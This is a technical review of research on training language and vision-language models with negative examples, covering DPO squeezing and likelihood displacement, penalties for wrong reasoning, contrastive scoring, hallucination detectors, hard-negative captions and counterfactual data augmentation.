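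The step on log p lowered the penalised token's probability by only 0.008, but the most likely token's probability rose by 0.10. The rest of that gain came from the second and third tokens, which were not penalised. Their logits also rose, but by less than the most likely token's, because the step raises each unpenalised token's logit in proportion to its probability.

If the model had been right 70% of the time in such cases, it would now be overconfident by 10 percentage points, although the training example contained no evidence about the favourite. Ranking also gets worse, because the second acceptable answer is now closer in probability to the wrong ones.

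The outcome depends on the starting probabilities and on which token is penalised. If all four tokens had started at 0.25, the three unpenalised ones would each have risen to about 0.30. If training had penalised the most likely token instead, every other token would have risen, and the most likely token would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.60 with log p and to 0.44 with unlikelihood. Unlikelihood has its strongest effect on mistakes the model is likely to make, while minimising log p has its strongest effect on mistakes the model already tends to avoid. Minimising log p also has no stopping point, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. Wick and colleagues give this as the reason for not simply subtracting the log-probability of bad text from that of good text.

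### Direct preference optimisation

Much of the negative data in current use enters training through direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. If P⁺ and P⁻ are the model's probabilities for the two answers, and R⁺ and R⁻ are the probabilities from a frozen copy made before training, the loss is

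−log σ(β × [log(P⁺ ÷ R⁺) − log(P⁻ ÷ R⁻)])

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer sets.

The loss depends only on how the probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the rejected one falls from 0.10 to 0.01. With β at 0.1, the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.62, even though the model has become less likely to give the answer people preferred.

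DPO takes a step to lower the log probability of the rejected answer. The step shrinks as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, but at the start of training it has the same strength whether the rejected answer was likely or not. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the result the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that such a step always lowers the probability of the penalised option and always raises that of the most probable other option. The remaining options tend to lose probability, and they lose more when the model was already confident and when the penalised option was already unlikely.

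To look for the effect in language models, the researchers trained several small ones, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of many possible answers to 500 of the prompts. Preferred answers, rejected answers and paraphrases of both all became less likely. The researchers then took the model's most probable token at each position in every preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than that of the preferred answers had risen during ordinary finetuning.

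Whether this does harm depends on what the model favoured beforehand. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) describes a harmful case in models that answer questions about images. Invented details could remain the model's most probable tokens after training if the preferred and rejected answers came from another source, but not if the model had written them itself. The four-token example suggests that this is because lowering the probability of an answer the model would never have written leaves its usual mistake untouched, and may even strengthen it.

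Ren and Sutherland also offer an explanation of hallucination, but it concerns ordinary finetuning on preferred answers. During this finetuning, the correct answer to one question became more probable as an answer to other questions in the training set. A model might then use facts from one answer in response to an unrelated question. They inferred this from probabilities and did not count false statements, so the mechanism is plausible, but their results are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

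One remedy for squeezing was to train the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable. Before DPO, this model's answers were slightly worse than those of a normally prepared model. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT judged its answers better than the other model's 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. However, the rejected answers in these datasets are often reasonable ones that people liked less, so training a model to imitate outright falsehoods before DPO would be riskier.

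### When the two answers are alike

The squeezing argument covers only the penalty on the rejected answer. If both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, only those two tokens' logits should move, because the side effects on the other logits cancel exactly. The penalty on the rejected token raises each remaining token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability, and the reward for the preferred token lowers it by the same amount.

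Yet the preferred token's probability can collapse even here, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues found in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the preferred answer becomes less probable while the loss improves. In their simplest experiment, each prompt contained a statement that the model had to respond to with one token. They trained on a single prompt at a time and recorded the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs.

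| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |

Llama-3-8B had the biggest fall in probability, but this fall is the least worrying because the model only moved from "Yes" to the same word with different capitalization or a space in front. A calibration measure that groups answers by meaning, like the one Nakkiran and colleagues used, would hardly change. In the other three rows, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

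A real model can't change one logit without changing others, because it computes each word's logit by combining a stored vector for that word with the same internal state. If the word vectors are held fixed, DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector.

Suppose the vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−1.5, 0) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". The first number runs from denial to agreement, and the second is higher for short everyday replies. "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, 1). Multiplying each entry of this difference by the matching entry of a word's vector and adding the results gives the change in that word's logit, which is 0.5 for "No" and 1.5 for "Yes". "Yes" gains more because "Never" is the stronger denial, so moving from "Never" towards "No" is also a move towards agreement.

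For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's activations over each whole answer. They split a preference dataset by this score and trained on each part separately. Training on parts with higher scores lowered the probability of the preferred answers more, while training on the part with the lowest scores raised it, as intended.

When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the model was mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller model, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop. The experiment measured refusals, not false statements, but nothing in the mechanism is specific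 to refusals.

This complicates the idea that near misses make the best negative examples. In Gold's number problem, a counterexample close to the boundary ruled out the largest number of wrong candidates, but in DPO, a negative example close to the right answer can lower that answer's probability. Distant negatives can also cause problems. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", which the model can already tell apart from the right answer. A good negative for DPO would have to be something the model might write, yet differ clearly from the preferred answer in the model's activations.

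Those two requirements are compatible. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement, so a pair that differs by one decisive word may be distinct enough.

Researchers have not settled whether squeezing and displacement are separate problems. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as one problem and attributes it to penalties that move the model fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. It proposes a training method that favours parameters whose surroundings also have a low loss. The exact cancellation for single tokens suggests that the same symptom can arise in at least two ways, through competition for probability and through shared internal representations.

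### Learning from wrong reasoning

Penalties have worked better in training models to solve mathematics problems, where the wrong text is usually the model's own failed attempts. A token with probability p appears in only a fraction p of attempts, so if training penalises it by log p each time, the average push on its logit is p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p. When p is 0.01, the push is about 0.01, almost the same as under unlikelihood. Sampling from the model therefore removes most of the pressure on tokens it is very unlikely to write. This calculation is simplified, because training usually penalises a whole failed solution, including its correct steps. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a score for identifying harmful tokens before each update.

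Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained on penalties alone, with no reward for correct solutions. *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares four of its authors, says this preserved what the model was already confident about while reducing overfitting.

Preserving confident knowledge and squeezing may be the same process with different starting points. Penalising an unlikely token moves probability towards the token the model already favours. This helps when the favoured token is the right next step, as it often is for a model that can already solve many of the problems, but hurts when it is an invented detail in an image description. On this reading, the mathematics results don't contradict those on DPO, but they give little reason to expect the same benefit on questions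 where the model's first guess is usually wrong.

Pei and colleagues built their own method around penalties that require no correct answers. The model attempts a problem, then writes an instruction describing a bad habit that would spoil the solution, beginning "You are a student who...". A frozen copy of the model computes each token's probability in the attempt with and without this instruction. Where the instruction makes a token more probable, training penalises that token in proportion to the increase. Another term keeps the model close to its original probabilities. When the researchers removed it, training collapsed partway through.

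The researchers used a bounded version of the unlikelihood loss, 1 ÷ (2 − p), where p is the probability the model gives a token. Its push on the token's logit is p(1 − p) ÷ (2 − p)², which is largest when p is two-thirds and falls to zero as p approaches 1. The standard loss has a push equal to p, so it pushes hardest where the model is most confident. They argue that nearly all tokens above 0.9 are punctuation, prepositions and fixed phrases, which appear in careful and careless solutions alike. Penalising these tokens at full strength would damage the model's ability to write.

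| Loss | Push when p = 0.01 | Push when p = 0.60 | Push when p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Bounded version | 0.0025 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The bounded loss keeps the model from unlearning commas, but it also preserves confident errors. A falsehood that the model writes with probability 0.99 receives almost no correction. That may be acceptable in mathematics, where the wrong step is often one the model was unsure of, but the loss would be a poor choice for removing a false belief that a model holds firmly.

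When the models answered without an extended reasoning phase, average accuracy on seven sets of competition mathematics problems rose by 2.3 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 points for one with 4 billion and 6.0 points for one with 8 billion. With that phase switched on, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 3.0 points.

It is less clear what the models learned from. Pei and colleagues report that replacing the careless-student instruction with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage also worked well, and they present this as an option that needs fewer resources. This suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on realistic mistakes. Perhaps the model learned to resist distraction in general. Nobody checked that the penalised tokens were wrong, so the method is only loosely a case of learning from false data.

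Other work focuses more on the quality of the errors. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, for use as negatives. It also cites Tian and colleagues (2026), who found that training a model to imitate wrong reasoning can improve its results on unfamiliar kinds of problem. This may be because a wrong solution can contain many sound steps, which the model learns. That explanation would not apply to a document whose central claim is false.

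### Confidence without calibration

Pei and colleagues say that their method prevents overconfidence, and as evidence they count words that signal reconsideration, such as "Wait". On three sets of competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model used an average of 3.6 such words per answer before training and 7.5 after. When the model was instead trained to imitate a copy of itself that had seen the correct solution, the average fell to 2.2. The gains in accuracy suggest that the reconsidering was useful, but the count doesn't measure confidence in the final answer, since a model can write "Wait" and still end up 95% sure of a wrong one.

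The other experiments also do not test calibration, because none of their measures compares confidence with accuracy. Welleck and colleagues measured repetition and fluency, and Wick and colleagues measured grammatical choices. Ren and Sutherland tracked log-probabilities and judges' preferences, and Razin and colleagues tracked token probabilities and refusals.

Researchers could use Nakkiran and colleagues' sampling method to measure confidence before and after training, and check whether it grew faster than accuracy. If squeezing works as the arithmetic predicts, the gap between confidence and accuracy should widen most when the rejected answers are ones the model would never have given, and least when they are mistakes it often makes.

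## Experiments that pair right answers with near misses

Researchers can also use wrong answers without penalising them. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained two copies of the same model, one to imitate right answers and the other to imitate wrong ones. They then scored each possible answer to a question by subtracting one log probability from the other:

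score = log P₊(answer | question) − log P₋(answer | question)

P₊ comes from the copy trained on right answers and P₋ from the copy trained on wrong ones. Although the second copy learns to write falsehoods, using it alongside the first makes it possible to reject them.

### Two copies and a subtraction

The main test was ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice grade-school science questions. One question asks which substance is a compound and offers sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water. For a question like this, the first copy would learn to answer "table salt", and the second would learn to give a randomly chosen wrong option, such as "salt water". Hamdan and Yuret had 6,615 questions for training and another 1,172 for testing. They also used HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short description.

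| Model | Test | Before finetuning | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Most of the improvement on ARC came between 64 and 256 wrong answers. Going from 64 to 128 took only eight more training steps and added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. The right answers were hardly needed, and results were similar when the researchers used the original model in place of the first copy.

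The scoring method probably makes the jump look more sudden than it was. Before training, the two copies are identical, so every option scores zero and the method can't distinguish between them. An ordinary model starts at 60%, so some of the steep rise must be a recovery of accuracy that the original model already had. Hamdan and Yuret say that a wrong answer can improve accuracy ten times as much as a right one during this phase, but the final accuracies are a fairer comparison.

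Those still favour wrong answers by a wide margin, and the changes in probability help explain why. On the test questions, the copy trained on right answers gave more probability to the right option and less to unrelated text, but the probability of the most likely wrong option hardly fell. Learning to say "table salt" evidently does little to rule out "salt water", which is just as short and scientific. The copy trained on wrong answers gave much more probability to wrong options and less to right ones, although its finetuning had never included a right answer.

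As an invented example, suppose the first copy gives "table salt" a log probability of −4.0 and "salt water" −3.8, so on its own it would wrongly choose "salt water". If the second copy gives them −4.6 and −3.1, subtracting these from the first copy's values leaves scores of 0.6 and −0.7, so "table salt" is chosen instead.

### Plausible and unrelated wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret also varied the source of the wrong answers, taking some from the same question ("salt water"), some from a different ARC question ("reduce the energy requirements") and some from an unrelated test ("is playing the piano"). More plausible wrong answers gave higher accuracy, as the near-miss idea would predict. But even unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%, compared with 66% from right answers alone.

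Unrelated text can't teach a model which scientific claims are false, so something else must be helping. A copy trained to give unrelated answers may depend less on the question. Subtracting its log probability would then remove some of the advantage that common phrases have in any context, leaving a better measure of how well the answer fits this question. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) describes an older correction that does much the same thing without finetuning. It divides an answer's probability by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone. Hamdan and Yuret did not compare their method with this correction, so it is unclear how much of the 70% depends on wrong answers.

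### Whether the model already knew

Hamdan and Yuret argue that wrong answers to a few hundred questions can't supply the facts needed to answer other questions. They conclude that the model must already have had this knowledge and that the training made it usable.

Other evidence supports this. Borchmann found that Mistral-7B, with no finetuning, scored 54.1% on ARC-Challenge when it judged each option separately and 74.6% when the prompt listed all the options. Changing the prompt alone therefore raised the score by about 20 points. (Hamdan and Yuret's starting figure of 60% is higher, probably because their prompts included 25 solved examples.) *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) compared open questions with multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Llama-3.1-8B reliably chose the right option for 60% of the questions it had got wrong in open form. In these cases, the right answer already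 ranked near the top in the model's internal state.

For the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the figure was only 6%. If wrong answers work by releasing knowledge a model already has, they should help a model of that size much less. Hamdan and Yuret's smallest model had 3 billion parameters and gained as much on ARC as Mistral-7B did, so their experiment doesn't test this prediction.

The main rival explanation is that people and programs write wrong options in a recognisable style. Chandak, Goel and colleagues finetuned a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). The model scored 87% on HellaSwag, where guessing would give 25%, so much of the 96% in the table above could come from style. The same method scored only 39% on MMLU, where guessing would also give 25% and the questions come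 from human examinations. ARC also uses examination questions, and *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that seeing the question helped models on ARC more than seeing all the options did.

The unrelated answers came from a different test, so they can't have taught the style of ARC's wrong options, and style can't explain the first 70%. It could explain part of the rise from 70% to 81%. Borchmann estimated that 31% of ARC-Challenge questions are hard to answer without comparing options, such as which of several animals has the greatest mass. A method that scored each option separately, guessed among four options on that 31% and got every other question right would reach about 77%. It could score higher, since an elephant is likely to be the heaviest animal on any list, but 81% is high enough to suspect that style helped. Training and testing both copies without the questions would show how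 much style contributes.

On balance, existing knowledge probably explains a good part of the ARC result. The HellaSwag result is much weaker evidence for it.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

The subtraction works only when someone supplies the possible answers, and choosing an answer is easier than writing one. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B difficult mathematics problems both as multiple choice and as questions where it had to write the answer. Agreement between the two results was only 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In most of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but could not produce the answer itself.

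Contrastive decoding applies a similar subtraction to each token as a model generates text. *HICD* (2025), for example, favours tokens that are more likely under the original model than under a version altered to hallucinate more. The evidence that this works is mixed. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that contrastive decoding did not stop models from describing objects that weren't in an image. In free-form descriptions, the improvement came from an accompanying rule that excludes improbable tokens.

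Generating text with Hamdan and Yuret's score would require such a rule, because a nonsense token can score higher than a sensible one. If the first copy gives a nonsense token a probability of 0.0001 and the second gives it 0.000001, the ratio is 100. A sensible token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 has a ratio of only 2. This problem doesn't arise in multiple-choice tests, because the nonsense token is never one of the options.

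The experiment did not measure calibration either. Under the noise-contrastive formula, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a score of 0.6 would mean a 65% chance that an answer is right, but nobody checked whether about 65% of answers with that score were right. The two copies better separate right answers from wrong ones on these tests, but they might still be badly overconfident.

### False answers for training detectors

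A hallucination detector predicts whether an answer is false, given the question and a source text. In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) trained detectors by direct preference optimisation on 17,000 examples from MedHallu, a medical dataset, and HaluEval, a general one. The examples included machine-written false answers. A separate fact-checking model rated how well the source text seemed to support each false answer. The researchers discarded the least convincing false answers and presented the rest from easiest to hardest to detect.

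This worked fairly well for a model with 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 56.6% to 78.2% on MedHallu and from 73.2% to 76.7% on HaluEval. Convincing falsehoods were more useful as negatives than ordinary failed answers, which gave an accuracy of 71.7% on MedHallu. Ordering by difficulty also helped. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are false with the share of false answers that the detector flags, was 75.9% on MedHallu with the ordering and 69.4% with random sampling. The difference on HaluEval was larger.

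The F1 score is misleading for the model with 1 billion parameters. On MedHallu, it rose from 10.8% to 66.4%, while accuracy rose only from 49.4% to 52.7%. A detector that calls every answer false would get an F1 score of 66.7% on a test where half the answers are false. The model had mostly learned to call answers false, and was barely better at distinguishing false answers from true ones.

The larger detector also generalized poorly. Trained on MedHallu alone, it scored 59.3% on HaluEval, 14 points lower than before training. Training it on both datasets raised its accuracy on three others by 2.5 to 6.4 points, but only to between 57% and 63%.

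One reason for poor transfer may be that the false answers are longer than the true ones. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that in HaluEval's question-answering set, false answers averaged 66 characters and true ones 14. About 90% of the true answers had fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. Labeling every answer of 25 characters or more as false, and the rest as true, would therefore be right about 92% of the time on a balanced test. That beats both Pandit and colleagues' detector and GPT-4o, which scored 86.7% in their comparison. The detector scored too low to have learned this rule completely, but learning even part of it would have raised its score without helping it catch short false answers, such as an invented date.

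HaluEval isn't unusual in this. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers about financial filings and found that the false ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers a model gave in ordinary use also tended to be longer, so the difference isn't purely an accident of how people build datasets. It also found that detecting wrong answers by length alone often worked as well as more elaborate methods. A detector that relies on length may therefore do quite well in practice even though it has learned little about what is true.

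### Captions with swapped words

Research on images and captions offers the clearest evidence of what near misses teach, because researchers there have tested for such shortcuts directly. Much of it uses CLIP, a model that turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and scores how well they match. During training, CLIP sees a batch of images with their captions and has to pair them up. For each image, with s as the matching score, the loss is

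−log [exp(s of the right caption) ÷ Σ exp(s of each caption in the batch)]

The other captions in the batch serve as negatives, but they usually describe quite different scenes, so a model can find the right caption from its words and ignore their order.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, showed that CLIP largely ignores word order. Given a picture and a choice such as "the horse is eating the grass" or "the grass is eating the horse", it was right only 63% of the time. The researchers then finetuned CLIP with similar images and word-swapped captions added to each batch, using the swapped captions as negatives. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on such relations. Accuracy at matching properties to objects rose from 62% to 71%, and accuracy at picking one correct caption over four scrambled ones rose from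 46% to 86%. NegCLIP lost little performance on ordinary image tasks.

However, a model could pass many of these tests without using the picture. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tried two programs that read only the captions, one rating plausibility and the other grammar. On nine of ten existing tests, such programs beat the best of 17 CLIP models. The wrong captions were often ungrammatical or described impossible events, like grass eating a horse. Training on them might improve a model's sense of what is possible, but it might not make the model any better at checking a caption against an image.

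Hsieh and colleagues built a test, SugarCrepe, to remove these clues. ChatGPT wrote fluent, sensible but wrong captions, people removed any that fit the image, and the researchers balanced the rest so that plausibility and grammar no longer revealed the right caption. They then compared CLIP models finetuned with and without wrong captions on the same set of images.

| Wrong captions used in training | Score on the same kind of wrong caption, without → with | Score on the closest SugarCrepe test, without → with |
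|---|---|---|
| One word replaced | 77.1% → 94.5% | 84.8% → 88.3% |
| Two words swapped | 68.8% → 94.5% | 70.8% → 76.2% |
| "No" or "not" added | 61.2% → 99.5% | 85.6% → 85.8% |

The last row is the clearest case. Every wrong caption in that training set contained a negation, so a model could get a nearly perfect score by marking down captions with "no" or "not" in them. This didn't help with wrong captions that lacked those words. The first two rows show some real improvement, but much less than the older tests had suggested.

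### Harmless rewordings

Even SugarCrepe misses another shortcut, because its wrong captions are all altered versions of right ones. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, added a reworded caption that was still correct, such as "a brown dog grasping" for "a brown dog holding". A model passed only if it scored both correct captions above the wrong one. On captions with one replaced word, the results were:

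| Model | Original beats wrong caption | Original and rewording both beat it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% |
| DAC-LLM, trained with wrong captions | 87.6% | 48.9% |
| Kamath and colleagues, wrong captions only | 73.9% | 55.7% |
| Kamath and colleagues, wrong captions and rewordings | 69.0% | 58.0% |
| People | 97% | 97% |

DAC-LLM's lead over CLIP shrank from 26 points to 2. On average, DAC-LLM scored the correct rewordings slightly lower than the wrong captions. It also scored the original captions lower than CLIP did, which could cause problems for anyone using the scores to filter data.

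Kamath and colleagues attribute this oversensitivity to training data in which every altered caption was wrong, so the model only had to learn to detect alterations. The same reasoning applies to the earlier cases. A model learns whatever feature separates the negative examples from the positive ones, and if an easy feature is enough, training does little to make it learn a harder one. The easy feature may be the length of an answer, the word "not" or signs of editing. The researchers also say that the oversensitivity spreads from one kind of alteration to another, but their figures give little support for this, since models trained on swapped words were less sensitive than plain CLIP to harmless replacements.

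Adding correct rewordings to the training data, as in the fourth row, helped. But the model still did far worse than people, and training on one kind of rewording did not help with the other. Training on rewordings without any wrong captions had the opposite problem, since the model could learn that changes to a caption never matter.

*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) improved on this. It placed two images side by side and gave each pair four correct captions and one wrong one. The wrong caption swapped a word from one image's description with a word from the other's, and one of the correct captions reversed the order of the two sentences. On SugarCrepe++, a test that also requires two differently worded correct captions to both score higher than the wrong one, the best version raised CLIP's score from 69.5% to 76.0% for replaced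 words and from 45.7% to 61.5% for swapped words. DAC-LLM scored below plain CLIP on both, at 53.7% and 32.2%. The gain was smaller on Winoground, where a model has to match two images with two captions that use the same words. The new method's best score there was 10.7%, against 8.7% for CLIP.

Near misses may not be necessary. In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) trained on short phrases taken from the captions, such as "a red couch". Many images contain a couch and something red, so a model has to connect the colour with the object. The researchers used no altered captions and report better results than earlier methods on both SugarCrepe tests, but a modest drop in image classification. Test design has also improved; for example, *Auto-Comp* (2026) makes wrong captions by swapping colours or positions among the same objects, then checks that a language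 model can't identify them without the image.

Using near misses to teach a model what is impossible would raise the same difficulty. If the right examples all describe ordinary events, like chilling a drink with ice, and the wrong ones describe chilling it with fire, a model can succeed by rejecting anything unusual, and would then wrongly reject chilling it with snow. The right examples need to include strange but possible events, and the wrong ones should include impossible events that suit the topic. Michaelov and colleagues' sentences about a cure "discovered by the guest" (strange but possible) or "by the medication" (impossible but on topic) have this form, and would make a good test of whether the training had worked.

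## Experiments that edit examples to change the answer

In the caption experiments, every altered caption was wrong, so a model could do well just by spotting alterations. Counterfactual data augmentation avoids this by having an editor change each text just enough to make a different label correct, then training the model on both versions, each with its correct label.

For example, one film review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. An editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and 3 stars to 8, so the correct label went from negative to positive. A model trained only on the original might learn that sports films get bad reviews. With both versions in the data, "sports" appears once with each label and doesn't help predict it, so the model has to use the words that changed. The edited review expresses an opinion that nobody held, but its label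 is correct, so the model isn't learning to state a falsehood.

### The original experiment

The review comes from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019). The researchers paid online workers to edit 2,440 film reviews, with instructions to reverse the verdict, keep the text coherent and change nothing else. They then trained five kinds of model, including an LSTM, BERT (an early transformer) and a support vector machine (SVM), which here adds up a weight for each word. They trained each model below on about 3,400 reviews.

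| Model | Training reviews | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Original only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% |
| SVM | Half edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% |
| LSTM | Original only | 80.4% | 59.6% | 65.9% |
| LSTM | Half edited | 81.5% | 92.0% | 82.7% |
| BERT | Original only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| BERT | Half edited | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

The SVM trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on edited ones. It relied on words like "horror" and "romantic", which editors had no reason to change. BERT relied on such words much less, perhaps because it had already been trained on far more text.

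The improvement on edited reviews could partly come from learning the editors' habits, since BERT could distinguish edited reviews from original ones 77% of the time. The results on outside data are better evidence. Across five models and three outside sources (Amazon, Twitter and Yelp), training on the mixed data gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons.

### Results at equal data size

The benefit did not carry over to natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. Kaushik and colleagues had also collected edits for this task, which they combined with about 1,700 original examples to make a training set of 8,300. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared this set with 8,300 ordinary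 examples from the same source, using RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, and testing it on sentences from ten other kinds of text.

The two training sets gave similar accuracy. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but so did adding the same number of ordinary examples. Edited examples reuse most of the original wording, so the edited set had only 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Other researchers had found that editing an example takes workers about as long as writing a new one, so there is little reason to pay for edits.

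The model trained with edits did worse on one test than a model trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The test added "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which introduces a "not" without changing the right answer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits had strengthened an existing association between negation and contradiction. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) supports this. Among examples with a negation word, the share labelled as contradictions was higher in the edited data than in the originals.

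### Why partial edits can make a model worse

Joshi and He give a more general explanation. Suppose the first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It follows that "the two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can make this false by changing "eating" to "drinking". In the resulting pair, each verb appears with only one label, but "two" appears with both, so a model learns to check the verb and ignore the number. It would then label "the three children near the lady are eating something" as true. A model trained on ordinary data might have learned to check the number as well.

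In the mathematical version, each cue is a number that averages +m when the label is "yes" and −m when it is "no", with random noise of variance 1 around that average. A larger m means a more informative cue. In an invented example, m is 0.5 for the verb and 0.87 for the number word. A third cue, such as a mention of the outdoors, has an m of 1 in the training data but is unrelated to the label elsewhere. The model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results, and training sets the weights to minimise squared error.

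1. Without edits, each weight is m ÷ (1 + the sum of all the squared m's), which is m ÷ 3 here. The outdoors cue gets the largest weight.
2. Now an editor reverses the verb cue in every example and leaves the rest alone. Each value of the number cue then appears once with "yes" and once with "no", as does each value of the outdoors cue. Both cues become useless in training, and their weights fall to zero.
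3. The verb is the only cue left, with a weight of 0.5 ÷ 1.25, or 0.4.
4. If the editor reverses the number cue too, only the outdoors cue loses its weight. The model now has the best possible weights for new text.

| Training data | Verb weight | Number weight | Outdoors weight | Error on new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Verb edited | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
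| Verb and number edited | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |

The error is the average squared difference between the model's output and the best possible model's. Editing only the verb removed the misleading cue, but it also removed the more informative of the two genuine cues, and the error nearly doubled. If the genuine cues' values of m had been swapped, making the verb the stronger one, the error would have fallen to 0.07. Partial edits therefore do harm when the edited cues carry too little of the useful information.

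Joshi and He checked this on real data by sorting the inference edits by type and training RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time. Compared with training on ordinary data, training on edits that inserted words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%. But it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 67.8% on edits that replaced a word, and from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. Mixing more types of edit, while keeping the total at 1,400, improved accuracy on outside text.

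Training on replaced words doesn't always do harm. In a second dataset, made up of yes-or-no questions about a passage, it improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested. Film reviews may have worked well because a reviewer usually expresses a verdict in several places, so the editor has to change several cues, whereas one changed word can reverse the answer to an inference question.

Stronger models may also gain less from edited examples. On text from outside sources, BERT scored 60.2% after training on edited inference data and 59.7% after training on ordinary data. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data.

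### The method in 2025 and 2026

Language models can now write the edits, which removes much of the cost. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used machine-written edits that changed more of the text than people's minimal edits, and in some settings they worked better.

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, edited examples to counter known shortcuts. In a standard inference dataset, every pair whose second sentence contained "nobody is" was labelled a contradiction. GPT-5-mini rewrote the first sentence of such pairs to change the right answer, so the phrase now appeared with conflicting labels. A panel of models discarded doubtful edits. After training, a small classifier got both the original and edited versions right in 81.0% of test cases, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy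 on ordinary examples fell by only one point, to 88.4%, because half of each round's training data was a fresh sample of ordinary examples. The test edits came from the same process as the training edits, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of change.

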